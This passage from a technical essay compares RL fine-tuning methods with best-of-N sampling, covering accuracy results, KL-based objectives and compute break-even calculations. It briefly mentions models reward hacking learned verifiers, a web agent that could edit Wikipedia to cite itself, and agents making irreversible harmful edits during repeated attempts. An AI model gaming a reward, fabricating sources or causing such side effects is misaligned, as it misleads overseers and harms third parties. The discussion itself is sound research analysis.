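RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 iterations and finished slightly behind. Its responses had become much less varied by then, so new samples contained few new solutions to learn from. On the Llama model, Xiong and colleagues raised only the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets improbable words gain probability faster. RAFT++'s responses then stayed more varied, and it did better late in training. Negative examples therefore seem to help at least partly by preserving variety, which a developer can also do by other means.

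Some negative examples hurt training. When all four responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer makes all of them less likely without indicating what would be better. Removing these prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other change. GRPO already ignores them, and so does RAFT, because it keeps only correct responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. A version of REINFORCE that dropped prompts with all-wrong or all-correct responses scored 56.4% and 28.5%, as good as GRPO.

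### A less favourable result for imitation

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, found a larger role for negative examples. They trained three small models with LoRA on 1,800 problems from GSM8K, with eight responses per prompt. One version of GRPO ignored every response with a below-average reward. These are average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks:

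| Model | Before training | RAFT | GRPO, positive examples only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 17.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 20.1% |

(The paper prints 13.4% as the Llama model's starting average, but its five scores average 17.2%.)

For the two larger models, RAFT again achieved most of GRPO's gain, about 71% and 62%. It cut the smallest model's accuracy by more than half, and GRPO without negative examples also made that model worse. One possible cause is the reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. If RAFT keeps the top response even when all eight are wrong, a weak model learns to imitate wrong answers in the right format. Carrino and colleagues did not test this explanation. A RAFT control that discards prompts without a correct response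 would avoid the problem.

They also removed the ratios and clipping from GRPO while keeping the negative examples, and accuracy rose slightly on all three models. This seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' gain from adding ratios and clipping to RAFT. However, these corrections matter only when the model differs from the one that generated the samples, and the simplified version of GRPO assumes fresh samples from the current model. So how much a RAFT control needs them depends on how many updates it makes per batch.

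Both experiments compare the methods at equal numbers of samples, but not at equal compute. GRPO trains on every response whose reward differs from the group's average. RAFT trains on only an eighth of the responses when it keeps the best of every eight, so its training steps take less compute. At equal compute, RAFT could generate more samples.

### How developers have combined the methods

Meta described an early large-scale use of both methods in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained five successive versions of its chat model on human feedback, using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until the fourth version. After that, it applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. The PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each and took roughly 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model.

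*Llama 2* describes rejection sampling and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many responses to each prompt, while PPO draws one per prompt but updates the model before drawing the next batch. Repeating the rejection-sampling loop narrows the difference. Because PPO was applied after rejection sampling, a fair estimate of its contribution would compare the final model with the checkpoint where PPO started. Comparing the final model with the supervised model would also credit PPO with the effect of the earlier rejection-sampling rounds.

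The third version of the model learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. A control that uses only the latest samples may therefore perform worse than it could.

Meta also drew samples only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones to imitate them. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-Neo-2.7B had an average reward of 0.21 after RAFT on its own samples and 0.74 after training on selected samples from LLaMA-7B. In a comparison with RL, the samples must come from the policy that RL also starts from, because otherwise only the control gains knowledge from another model.

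For Llama 3, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from its latest chat model and used a reward model to select the best for the supervised training data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A base policy trained on such data has already learned from the reward model, so RL will appear to add less than if the base policy had been trained on human demonstrations alone.

### Aiming at the best-of-N distribution

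RAFT moves towards whatever best-of-K produces from a changing model, so nobody knows in advance where it will end. Best-of-N distillation sets a fixed target, the distribution of responses that best-of-N from the base policy would return. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, showed how close this is to ordinary RL. Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the response's reward quantile. The logarithm of this factor is

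log N + (N − 1) · log U

In KL-regularised RL, the log ratio of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference model is the reward divided by β, plus a constant. For best-of-N, the same log ratio is (N − 1) log U plus a constant, where U is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. Best-of-N is therefore the exact optimum of KL-regularised RL when the reward is log U and β is 1/(N − 1). At N = 16, β is about 0.067.

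Because of the logarithm, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases the reward as much as moving it from the median to the top. The policy therefore gains more from avoiding bad responses than from producing exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely.

A developer training a policy towards the best-of-N distribution has to choose how to measure the distance to it, and KL divergence differs by direction. The forward divergence averages over the responses that best-of-N returns, so minimising it means imitating those responses, as in RAFT. The backward divergence averages over the responses that the trained policy produces, and minimising it requires a policy gradient with log U as the reward.

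Suppose best-of-N's winners are divided equally between two styles of answer. A policy that has learned only the first style has a backward divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but an infinite forward divergence, because it never produces the second style. Another policy covers both styles equally but puts 20% of its probability on poor answers that best-of-N returns one time in a million. Its forward divergence is 0.22 nats and its backward divergence is 2.26. Imitation alone can therefore leave too many poor answers, and the policy gradient alone can lose variety.

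BOND minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences between the policy and the best-of-N distribution. In a summarisation test with N = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-N on both divergences. Using only the forward divergence, which trains the policy to imitate best-of-N samples, produced lower reward quantiles.

This training would take a lot of compute with a large N, so the practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the policy toward best-of-2 sampling from a slowly updated copy of itself, called the anchor. For each prompt, it draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy learns to imitate the better anchor response. The policy's own response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the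 time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, which is the log of its quantile.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, using four strengths of KL penalty for REINFORCE. J-BOND achieved a higher average reward at the same KL than REINFORCE did with any of the four penalties, though the paper shows this only in graphs. Google also used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

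REINFORCE must have fallen short of its target, the KL-regularised optimum, because no policy can get a higher average reward than that optimum at equal KL. The result therefore doesn't show that best-of-N is a better target for average reward. J-BOND's moving anchor may explain much of the difference. In a separate test, averaging the anchor gradually instead of replacing it every 50 steps gave the same reward at a clearly lower KL. The team did not report results for REINFORCE with a similar anchor. The runs also used different numbers of samples at each step, with three responses per prompt for J-BOND and two for REINFORCE.

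### Learning from the worst sample as well

Gui and colleagues also train a model to match best-of-N, but they use the worst of the N samples alongside the best. Their method, BoNBoN, relies on a property of the target distribution. On average, best-of-N raises the log-probability of the best sample relative to the worst by

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

This follows from the factor N · U^(N−1), because the average of log U is −1/N for the best of N samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. At N = 8, the relative increase is 18.2 nats. Training therefore has a known numerical target, whereas DPO and IPO require a search for the right regularisation strength.

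Matching this difference is not enough, because a model can do so by making both responses less probable, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds a term that trains the model to imitate the best sample.

Using that imitation term alone, which amounts to supervised training on the best of eight samples, improved the model only marginally. RAFT achieved large gains, but it draws new samples from the improved model over many rounds, while Gui and colleagues drew theirs once from the base policy. A single round of imitation would therefore be a weak baseline for comparison with an RL run that keeps generating new samples.

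BoNBoN reached higher win rates than DPO and IPO at a given KL divergence. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage other researchers have found for online methods may be artificial, but leave that comparison to future work.

### Why training for the average can hurt the best

All the methods so far are meant to make one sample as good as the best of several. A developer who expects to use best-of-N after training wants to improve the best of several samples instead, and ordinary RL may work against that.

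Suppose RL could produce either of two policies for a prompt, both equally far from the base policy. The steady policy always writes a response with a reward of 0.6. The variable policy writes one with a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.3, so RL prefers the steady policy. With a perfect selector, however, best-of-N from the variable policy has an average reward of

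1 − 0.7^N

| N | Steady policy | Variable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.997 |

When N is 3 or more, the policy not selected by RL is better. Extra samples from the steady policy don't help because they are all the same.

This conflict can't arise for a single prompt when answers are simply right or wrong. If a policy is correct with probability p, best-of-N with a perfect selector succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which always increases with p. The conflict then lies between prompts, because one set of parameters has to serve all of them. Differentiating the formula shows how much a small increase in p is worth:

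N · (1 − p)^(N−1)

Ordinary RL gives the same increase in p a weight of 1, whatever p is. Training for best-of-16 gives it a weight of 13.8 on a problem that the policy solves in 1% of attempts, about 1 at 17%, and 0.0005 at 50%. Ordinary RL will therefore give up a few rare successes on hard problems to solve a fairly easy one more reliably, even though best-of-16 would have solved the easy one anyway.

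For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is the expected highest reward among k samples, often written max@k. A sample then gets credit only for how much it raises the maximum. If four samples score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last gets a credit of 0.3 and the others get none. GRPO would compare each score with the average of 0.55 and also reinforce the response that scored 0.6, even though it doesn't raise the maximum.

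### Training a model for best-of-N

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) builds this aim into both supervised training and RL. The RL versions draw N responses and reward the policy according to the one a selector chooses. With right-or-wrong rewards, this gives more weight to hard problems, as in the formula above.

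"Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models" reports experiments on mathematics and code using Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the base policy had a pass@16 of 61.6%. Ordinary RL lowered it to 59.8%, while the best version of the paper's method, which trains the model for best-of-N sampling, raised it to 67.1%. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, training for best-of-32 with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary RL reduced it slightly.

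A learned verifier, which can only estimate which answers are correct, gave a smaller gain, raising best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. Ordinary RL against the same verifier did poorly, probably because of reward hacking.

The new method also improved single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. In theory, ordinary RL should do better at N = 1, since it optimises exactly that case. If it did worse, the RL run was a weak baseline, which may explain part of the new method's lead at N = 32. Training for best-of-32 also requires more samples per update than ordinary RL, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with a well-tuned RL run that generates as many samples.

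QUPO, Wang and Ying's objective for image generators, also beat the base policy at 128 samples per prompt, which ordinary RL did not. Together with the results for code and mathematics, this suggests that RL loses good rare samples partly because of what it optimises, and that developers can avoid some of this loss.

Before retraining a model, an operator can try changing the sampling temperature, which takes less compute. Chow and colleagues found that harder problems needed both more samples and a higher temperature. Meta found that its RLHF model needed a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 to get the highest reward from 10 to 100 samples, and that the best temperature changed during training. Comparing a base policy and its RL-trained version at one fixed temperature can therefore put either of them at a disadvantage. With a learned verifier, though, a high temperature can make additional samples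 harmful. In the tests on MATH, accuracy fell as N grew because the verifier sometimes gave the highest score to one of the additional bad answers.

Training also has to use the same verifier that will later select the answers. Models trained with the true reward improved pass@32 most, while the verifier-trained model barely improved it. But when the verifier selected the answer, the models trained with the true reward gained much less than the verifier-trained model. In both cases the verifier limited the result more than the policy did. The untrained Gemma model produced a correct answer among 32 samples for 60.0% of the problems, but the verifier's choice was correct for only 26.8%. Training the policy for best-of-32 closed 4 points of this 33-point gap.

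## Counting samples at use against compute in training

RL generates its extra samples once, during training, whereas best-of-N generates them for every query. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training of this kind as amortising the computation that inference-time methods perform for each new input. Whether this saves compute depends mainly on how many queries the model will serve.

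### What each method pays for

Researchers usually count compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. When a model with P parameters reads or writes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the token requires about 2P FLOPs. Training on a token requires about 6P, because working out how to change the parameters takes roughly another 4P. These approximations leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

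If the policy, the base policy and the reward model are all the same size, RL has these costs for every token of every training response:

| Step | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Generate the response | 2P |
| Score it with the reward model | 2P |
| Compute its probability under the base policy, for the KL penalty | 2P |
| Update the policy | 6P |
| Total | 12P |

PPO's value network would add to this total. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, count 10P for mathematics problems, which need no reward model, then use 12P to allow for overheads. RL's training compute also includes tuning runs, even those that fail.

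Best-of-N generates and scores N responses for every query. Both methods need the reward model, so training it can be left out of the comparison. But if a team collects new preference labels on the RL-trained policy's responses, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week, the cost of those labels counts toward RL.

### The break-even number

Let C be the one-off cost of RL, g the cost of generating one response and s the cost of scoring one. Best-of-N costs N(g + s) per query and the RL-trained model costs g, so RL becomes cheaper after

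M = C / (N(g + s) − g)

queries. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula for a different one-off cost, that of collecting demonstrations from a stronger model.

In a hypothetical case, all three models have 8 billion parameters. The RL run uses 100,000 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 tokens per response, for a total of 800 million tokens. At 12P FLOPs per token, the run takes about 7.7 × 10^19 FLOPs. Generating or scoring one response takes 8 × 10^12. For each query, best-of-16 generates 15 more responses than the RL-trained model and scores all 16, which adds about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOPs. This extra compute equals that of the RL run after about 310,000 queries, which a service would reach in about ten months at 1,000 queries a day or in less than eight hours at a million a day.

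The size of the models and the length of the responses cancel out if all the models are equally large and served responses are as long as training responses. The formula then becomes

M = 6S / (2N − 1)

where S is the number of training responses, here 1.6 million. A 70-billion-parameter model would have the same break-even number. Other changes to the example matter more:

| Change to the invented case | Break-even number |
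|---|---|
| None | 310,000 |
| Best-of-4 instead of best-of-16 | 1,370,000 |
| Best-of-64 instead of best-of-16 | 76,000 |
| Nine full-length tuning runs before the final one | 3,100,000 |
| Served responses of 2,000 tokens, training responses still 500 | 77,000 |
| A reward model with 1 billion parameters | 480,000 |
| A checker that costs almost nothing | 530,000 |

A comparison at equal quality should set N to the exchange rate. For WebGPT, that rate was estimated at about four, so using best-of-64 in this calculation would make RL's savings in sampling compute seem to offset its training compute 18 times sooner than they do at equal quality.

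A selector that needs a lot of compute favours RL. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found this for models that design proteins and DNA sequences. Where computing the reward took most of the compute, as in protein design, training saved more compute than it used after relatively few samples. In the invented case, RL scores 1.6 million responses in total and best-of-16 scores 16 per query, so the break-even number of queries would fall towards 100,000 as the selector's compute increased.

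A training method that uses less compute also lowers the number. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same samples would take about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, a little over a third as many as RL, because it updates the policy on only one response in 16.

### Published training budgets

The hypothetical RL run is somewhat larger than a published one. Sudalairaj and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 14,116 problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With eight responses per problem, training took 2.2 × 10^19 FLOPs, and with 16 it took about 3.6 × 10^19.

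The paper's method needed only 0.9 × 10^19 FLOPs for training. It first draws eight responses to each problem from the untrained model, then drops the problems that this model usually solves and most of those it never solves. During training, it generates fewer responses for the easier problems that remain. Its average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 15.8%, compared with 14.9% for DAPO with eight responses. If answers have 1,000 tokens and a program checks them with almost no compute, best-of-16 with a model of this size adds 2.1 × 10^14 FLOPs per query. This added compute would equal the method's training compute after about 42,000 queries, down from about 106,000 without the improvement.

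FLOPs are an unreliable guide to time or money. Generation accounts for only a sixth of the FLOPs in the table of RL compute, yet *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) notes that it often dominates the total expense of training. A model generates one token at a time, which can leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, while scoring and training can process a whole response at once. Comparing methods by training steps is also misleading, because some methods generate many more responses per step than others.

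Measured GPU-hours avoid this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, gives a time of about 28 hours on one H100, a recent Nvidia chip, for about 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. If best-of-16 added two GPU-seconds per query, a training run of that size would break even after about 50,000 queries. That result applies only to one set-up. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) calculates break-even numbers for a method that decides how much compute each query gets, and warns that they change with throughput or configuration.

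### Measured costs for images

Bhatnagar timed image generation with Stable Diffusion and a version trained with Flow-GRPO, an RL method. Either model takes 1.75 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds, nearly all of it for generation, since the VLM selector takes only 0.04 seconds per image. Generating one image with the RL-trained model instead saves about 27 seconds per prompt, which makes up for each 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

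The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which gives a break-even number of 267,000. A newer RL method reportedly reaches the same GenEval score after about 90 H100 hours. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, the break-even number falls to 36,000, so the choice of RL method alone changes it about sevenfold.

One RL image was also more accurate than best-of-16, so an operator who passed the break-even number would save compute and get more accurate images. On prompts that don't specify a position, a person needed only three base images to match RL, and the extra images take 3.5 seconds. RL would need about a million such prompts to recover 1,000 GPU-hours, not counting the person's time.

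### Spending the compute on a larger model

An operator with more compute per query could use a larger model instead of drawing more samples. Nakano and colleagues looked for the combinations of model size and N that gave the best reward-model score for a given amount of inference compute. They found that some best-of-N sampling was generally efficient, but not too much. For their main evaluations they chose three combinations on this frontier:

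| Model size | N | Parameters × N |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 3 billion |
| 13 billion | 16 | 208 billion |
| 175 billion | 64 | 11,200 billion |

The last column is roughly proportional to the compute per question. Best-of-16 from the 13-billion-parameter model uses only slightly more compute than a single answer from the largest model, so an operator with that much compute would do better to draw several samples from the smaller model.

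The team's other measurements help explain this. Doubling the number of parameters in the policy raised its score by roughly 0.09 points. If WebGPT's labelers valued one standard deviation of reward at about 0.32 points, as estimated earlier, going from one sample to two adds 0.18 points, and going from 32 to 64 adds 0.09. Each of these steps doubles the compute, so adding samples is the better choice at first, and near N = 64 it becomes about as good as enlarging the policy. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't explain why the smaller models reached their efficient limit at a smaller N. Nakano and colleagues paired each policy with a reward model of the same size, so weaker reward models may be the reason.

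On the same scale, RL's lead of 0.32 points with one sample equals the gain from about three and a half doublings of model size, or a model roughly twelve times as large. The frontier does not include the compute needed to train that larger model, which would be far more than an RL run uses.

### Three comparisons for three questions

The exchange rate comes from comparing best-of-N sampling from the base policy with one sample from the RL-trained policy. This comparison is useful for judging whether a gain needed RL, but it can't establish which method uses less compute.

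Comparing both models at the same N shows whether RL still helps an operator who plans to draw several samples anyway. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that works with a logic solver, using the same 180 problems at both equal and unequal N. When each model made four attempts and a majority vote picked the answer, the post-trained model was 9.9 points ahead. When the base model made 16 attempts, its accuracy was statistically similar to the post-trained model's with four. The first comparison measures the benefit of training at a fixed number of samples, while the second tests whether extra samples can substitute for training.

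The base policy also needs a good prompt in either design. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested base models whose responses began with a chosen opening, called a cue. With majority voting over equal numbers of samples, the RL-trained version did better than the cued base model for one of four models and worse for another. For the other two, there was no difference with two or more samples.

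An operator deciding what to buy needs a comparison at equal total cost, and this requires a number of queries. In the invented case, spending the whole cost of RL on best-of-N instead would allow these values of N:

| Queries served | N at equal total cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 480 |
| 100,000 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 |

A paper could therefore compare one RL sample with best-of-48 or best-of-5 and call either comparison fair. At 10,000 queries, the operator would probably not want to use the whole budget, because best-of-480 may select responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

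*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a mathematical analysis of a simpler version of this choice, using linear regression in place of a language model to compare drawing more samples with training on more data. When the reward is exactly right, the error of best-of-k falls in proportion to 1/k² for large k, so extra samples can be the better use of compute. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, and with a poor reward, extra samples eventually increase the error. The model is not trained with RL, so the result supports only the general pattern.

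### When responses differ in length

If it takes eight samples from the base policy to match one answer from the RL-trained model, but the RL-trained model's answers are four times as long, the base policy generates only twice as many tokens.

Longer answers can eliminate the compute saving from RL. Suppose the exchange rate in the invented case is four. If RL lengthens answers from 500 to 1,500 tokens, the break-even number rises from 1.37 million to 1.92 million, without counting the extra compute for longer responses during training. At 4,000 tokens, one RL answer takes as much compute as generating and scoring four 500-token answers, so RL never breaks even.

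Whether RL lengthens answers seems to depend on the task. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 responses per MATH500 question from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters before and after RL, and found no increase in length. *RM-R1* (2025) trained reward models that reason before they judge, and found that responses grew steadily longer when RL began without earlier training on reasoning examples. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that RL lengthened another such model's responses most on reasoning questions and hardly at all on chat, and slightly shortened them on safety questions.

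Agents can also take more turns after RL. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) used RL to train a model to request outside information while it reasoned, and the number of turns rose throughout training, even with a penalty on cost. In the *Sequent-Prover* result, by contrast, the base model made four times as many attempts as the post-trained model but used 6.6 times as many tokens, so its attempts were about 65% longer on average. Plotting accuracy against total tokens, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* does, avoids assuming that attempts are equally long.

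### Parallel samples and shared prompts

A chip can generate many responses at once, so best-of-16 doesn't have to take 16 times as long as generating one response. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 responses on a single H100, so best-of-480 needed either four chips or four times as long on one.

The user still has to wait for the longest response, since the selector can't compare all the candidates until it is finished. If one answer in ten is four times as long as the others, best-of-16 includes at least one long answer 81% of the time. An operator who needs fast replies may therefore prefer RL even when best-of-N uses less total compute.

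Best-of-N requires relatively less extra compute when prompts are long, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every sample. Suppose a user submits a 4,000-token document and wants a 500-token answer. One answer requires the model to process 4,500 tokens. Sixteen answers require 12,000 if they share the prompt, and a reward model that also processes the prompt only once adds another 12,000. Best-of-16 then requires processing 5.3 times as many tokens as one answer, compared with 32 times if both models process the document again for each candidate.

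RL can save compute in the same way during training. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for copying agents' environments, mentions versions of GRPO that start new attempts partway through an existing one, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the opening steps.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N completes every response, although a reward model can often give a bad one a low score from its first lines. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to hack into a bank account. One response opens with a warning that this is illegal, and another begins to explain how hackers work. The reward model scores the first higher before either is complete.

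Speculative rejection starts far more responses than the chip has memory to finish. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the partial responses, and the method stops a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half. The rest continue until memory runs short again. The method returns the highest-scoring finished response.

In one example, the team generated 1,000 responses to a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every response whose partial score was below that of the response with the highest final score would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. That partial score isn't known in advance, so this shows only what an ideal cut-off could save.

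In the main tests, speculative rejection on one chip reached rewards that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 chips to match, for Llama-3-8B with one of the reward models. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses left fewer chances to stop them. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the responses with those of best-of-120:

| Model | Win rate of best-of-3,840 | Win rate of speculative rejection |
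|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

Some of the saving may come from software, because the team wrote an efficient program for its own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library. The tests also used values of N far above the exchange rates of four to eight found in several experiments. With only four to eight samples, memory rarely runs out and stopping early saves less. If early stopping did halve the compute for best-of-16 in the invented case, the break-even number would roughly double, from 310,000 to 640,000.

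Using less compute for sampling doesn't make the selector more accurate. Bhatnagar also tried stopping weak candidates early, which reduced the compute needed for best-of-16, but no setting matched RL.

### Tasks that an agent cannot repeat

An agent changes the environment it works in, so each of its N attempts needs its own copy. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested several possible actions at each step by running each one in its own virtual machine, with copies of the current memory and disk. RL also needs copies for every group of attempts during training, but the trained agent can then work in a single environment.

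Running the environment can take more resources than running the model. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to carry out machine learning experiments, which can take minutes to hours each. Ordinary RL would have required running whole sequences of experiments during training, so they trained the agent on single steps taken from earlier runs. Counting only the language model's FLOPs would miss most of the resources these experiments use, for both RL and best-of-N.

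Some tasks are easy to repeat. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that running a web agent four times on each task, with a language model judging which attempts had succeeded, raised its success rate by more than 20 percentage points. WebGPT could run 64 sessions per question because it was limited to sending search queries and following links. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer.

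With such an agent, best-of-N increases the risk of harm, because the selector acts only after every attempt has finished. If one session in 1,000 makes a harmful edit, then with 64 sessions per question, 6.2% of questions will lead to at least one harmful edit. The selector can reject the answer from that session, but the edit remains. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring an agent's environment, lists deleted files and wrong database entries among the changes an operator may need to undo. Nobody can take back an email that someone has read or a payment that has gone to another company.

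For these tasks, as in the shopping example, the attempts must run in a simulator. *TSR* (2026) uses best-of-N in this way during RL training. In one example, an agent pushes boxes around a grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Best-of-4 finds an attempt that avoids the mistake, and the policy learns from that attempt. The trained agent may still fail in the real environment if the simulator left something out.
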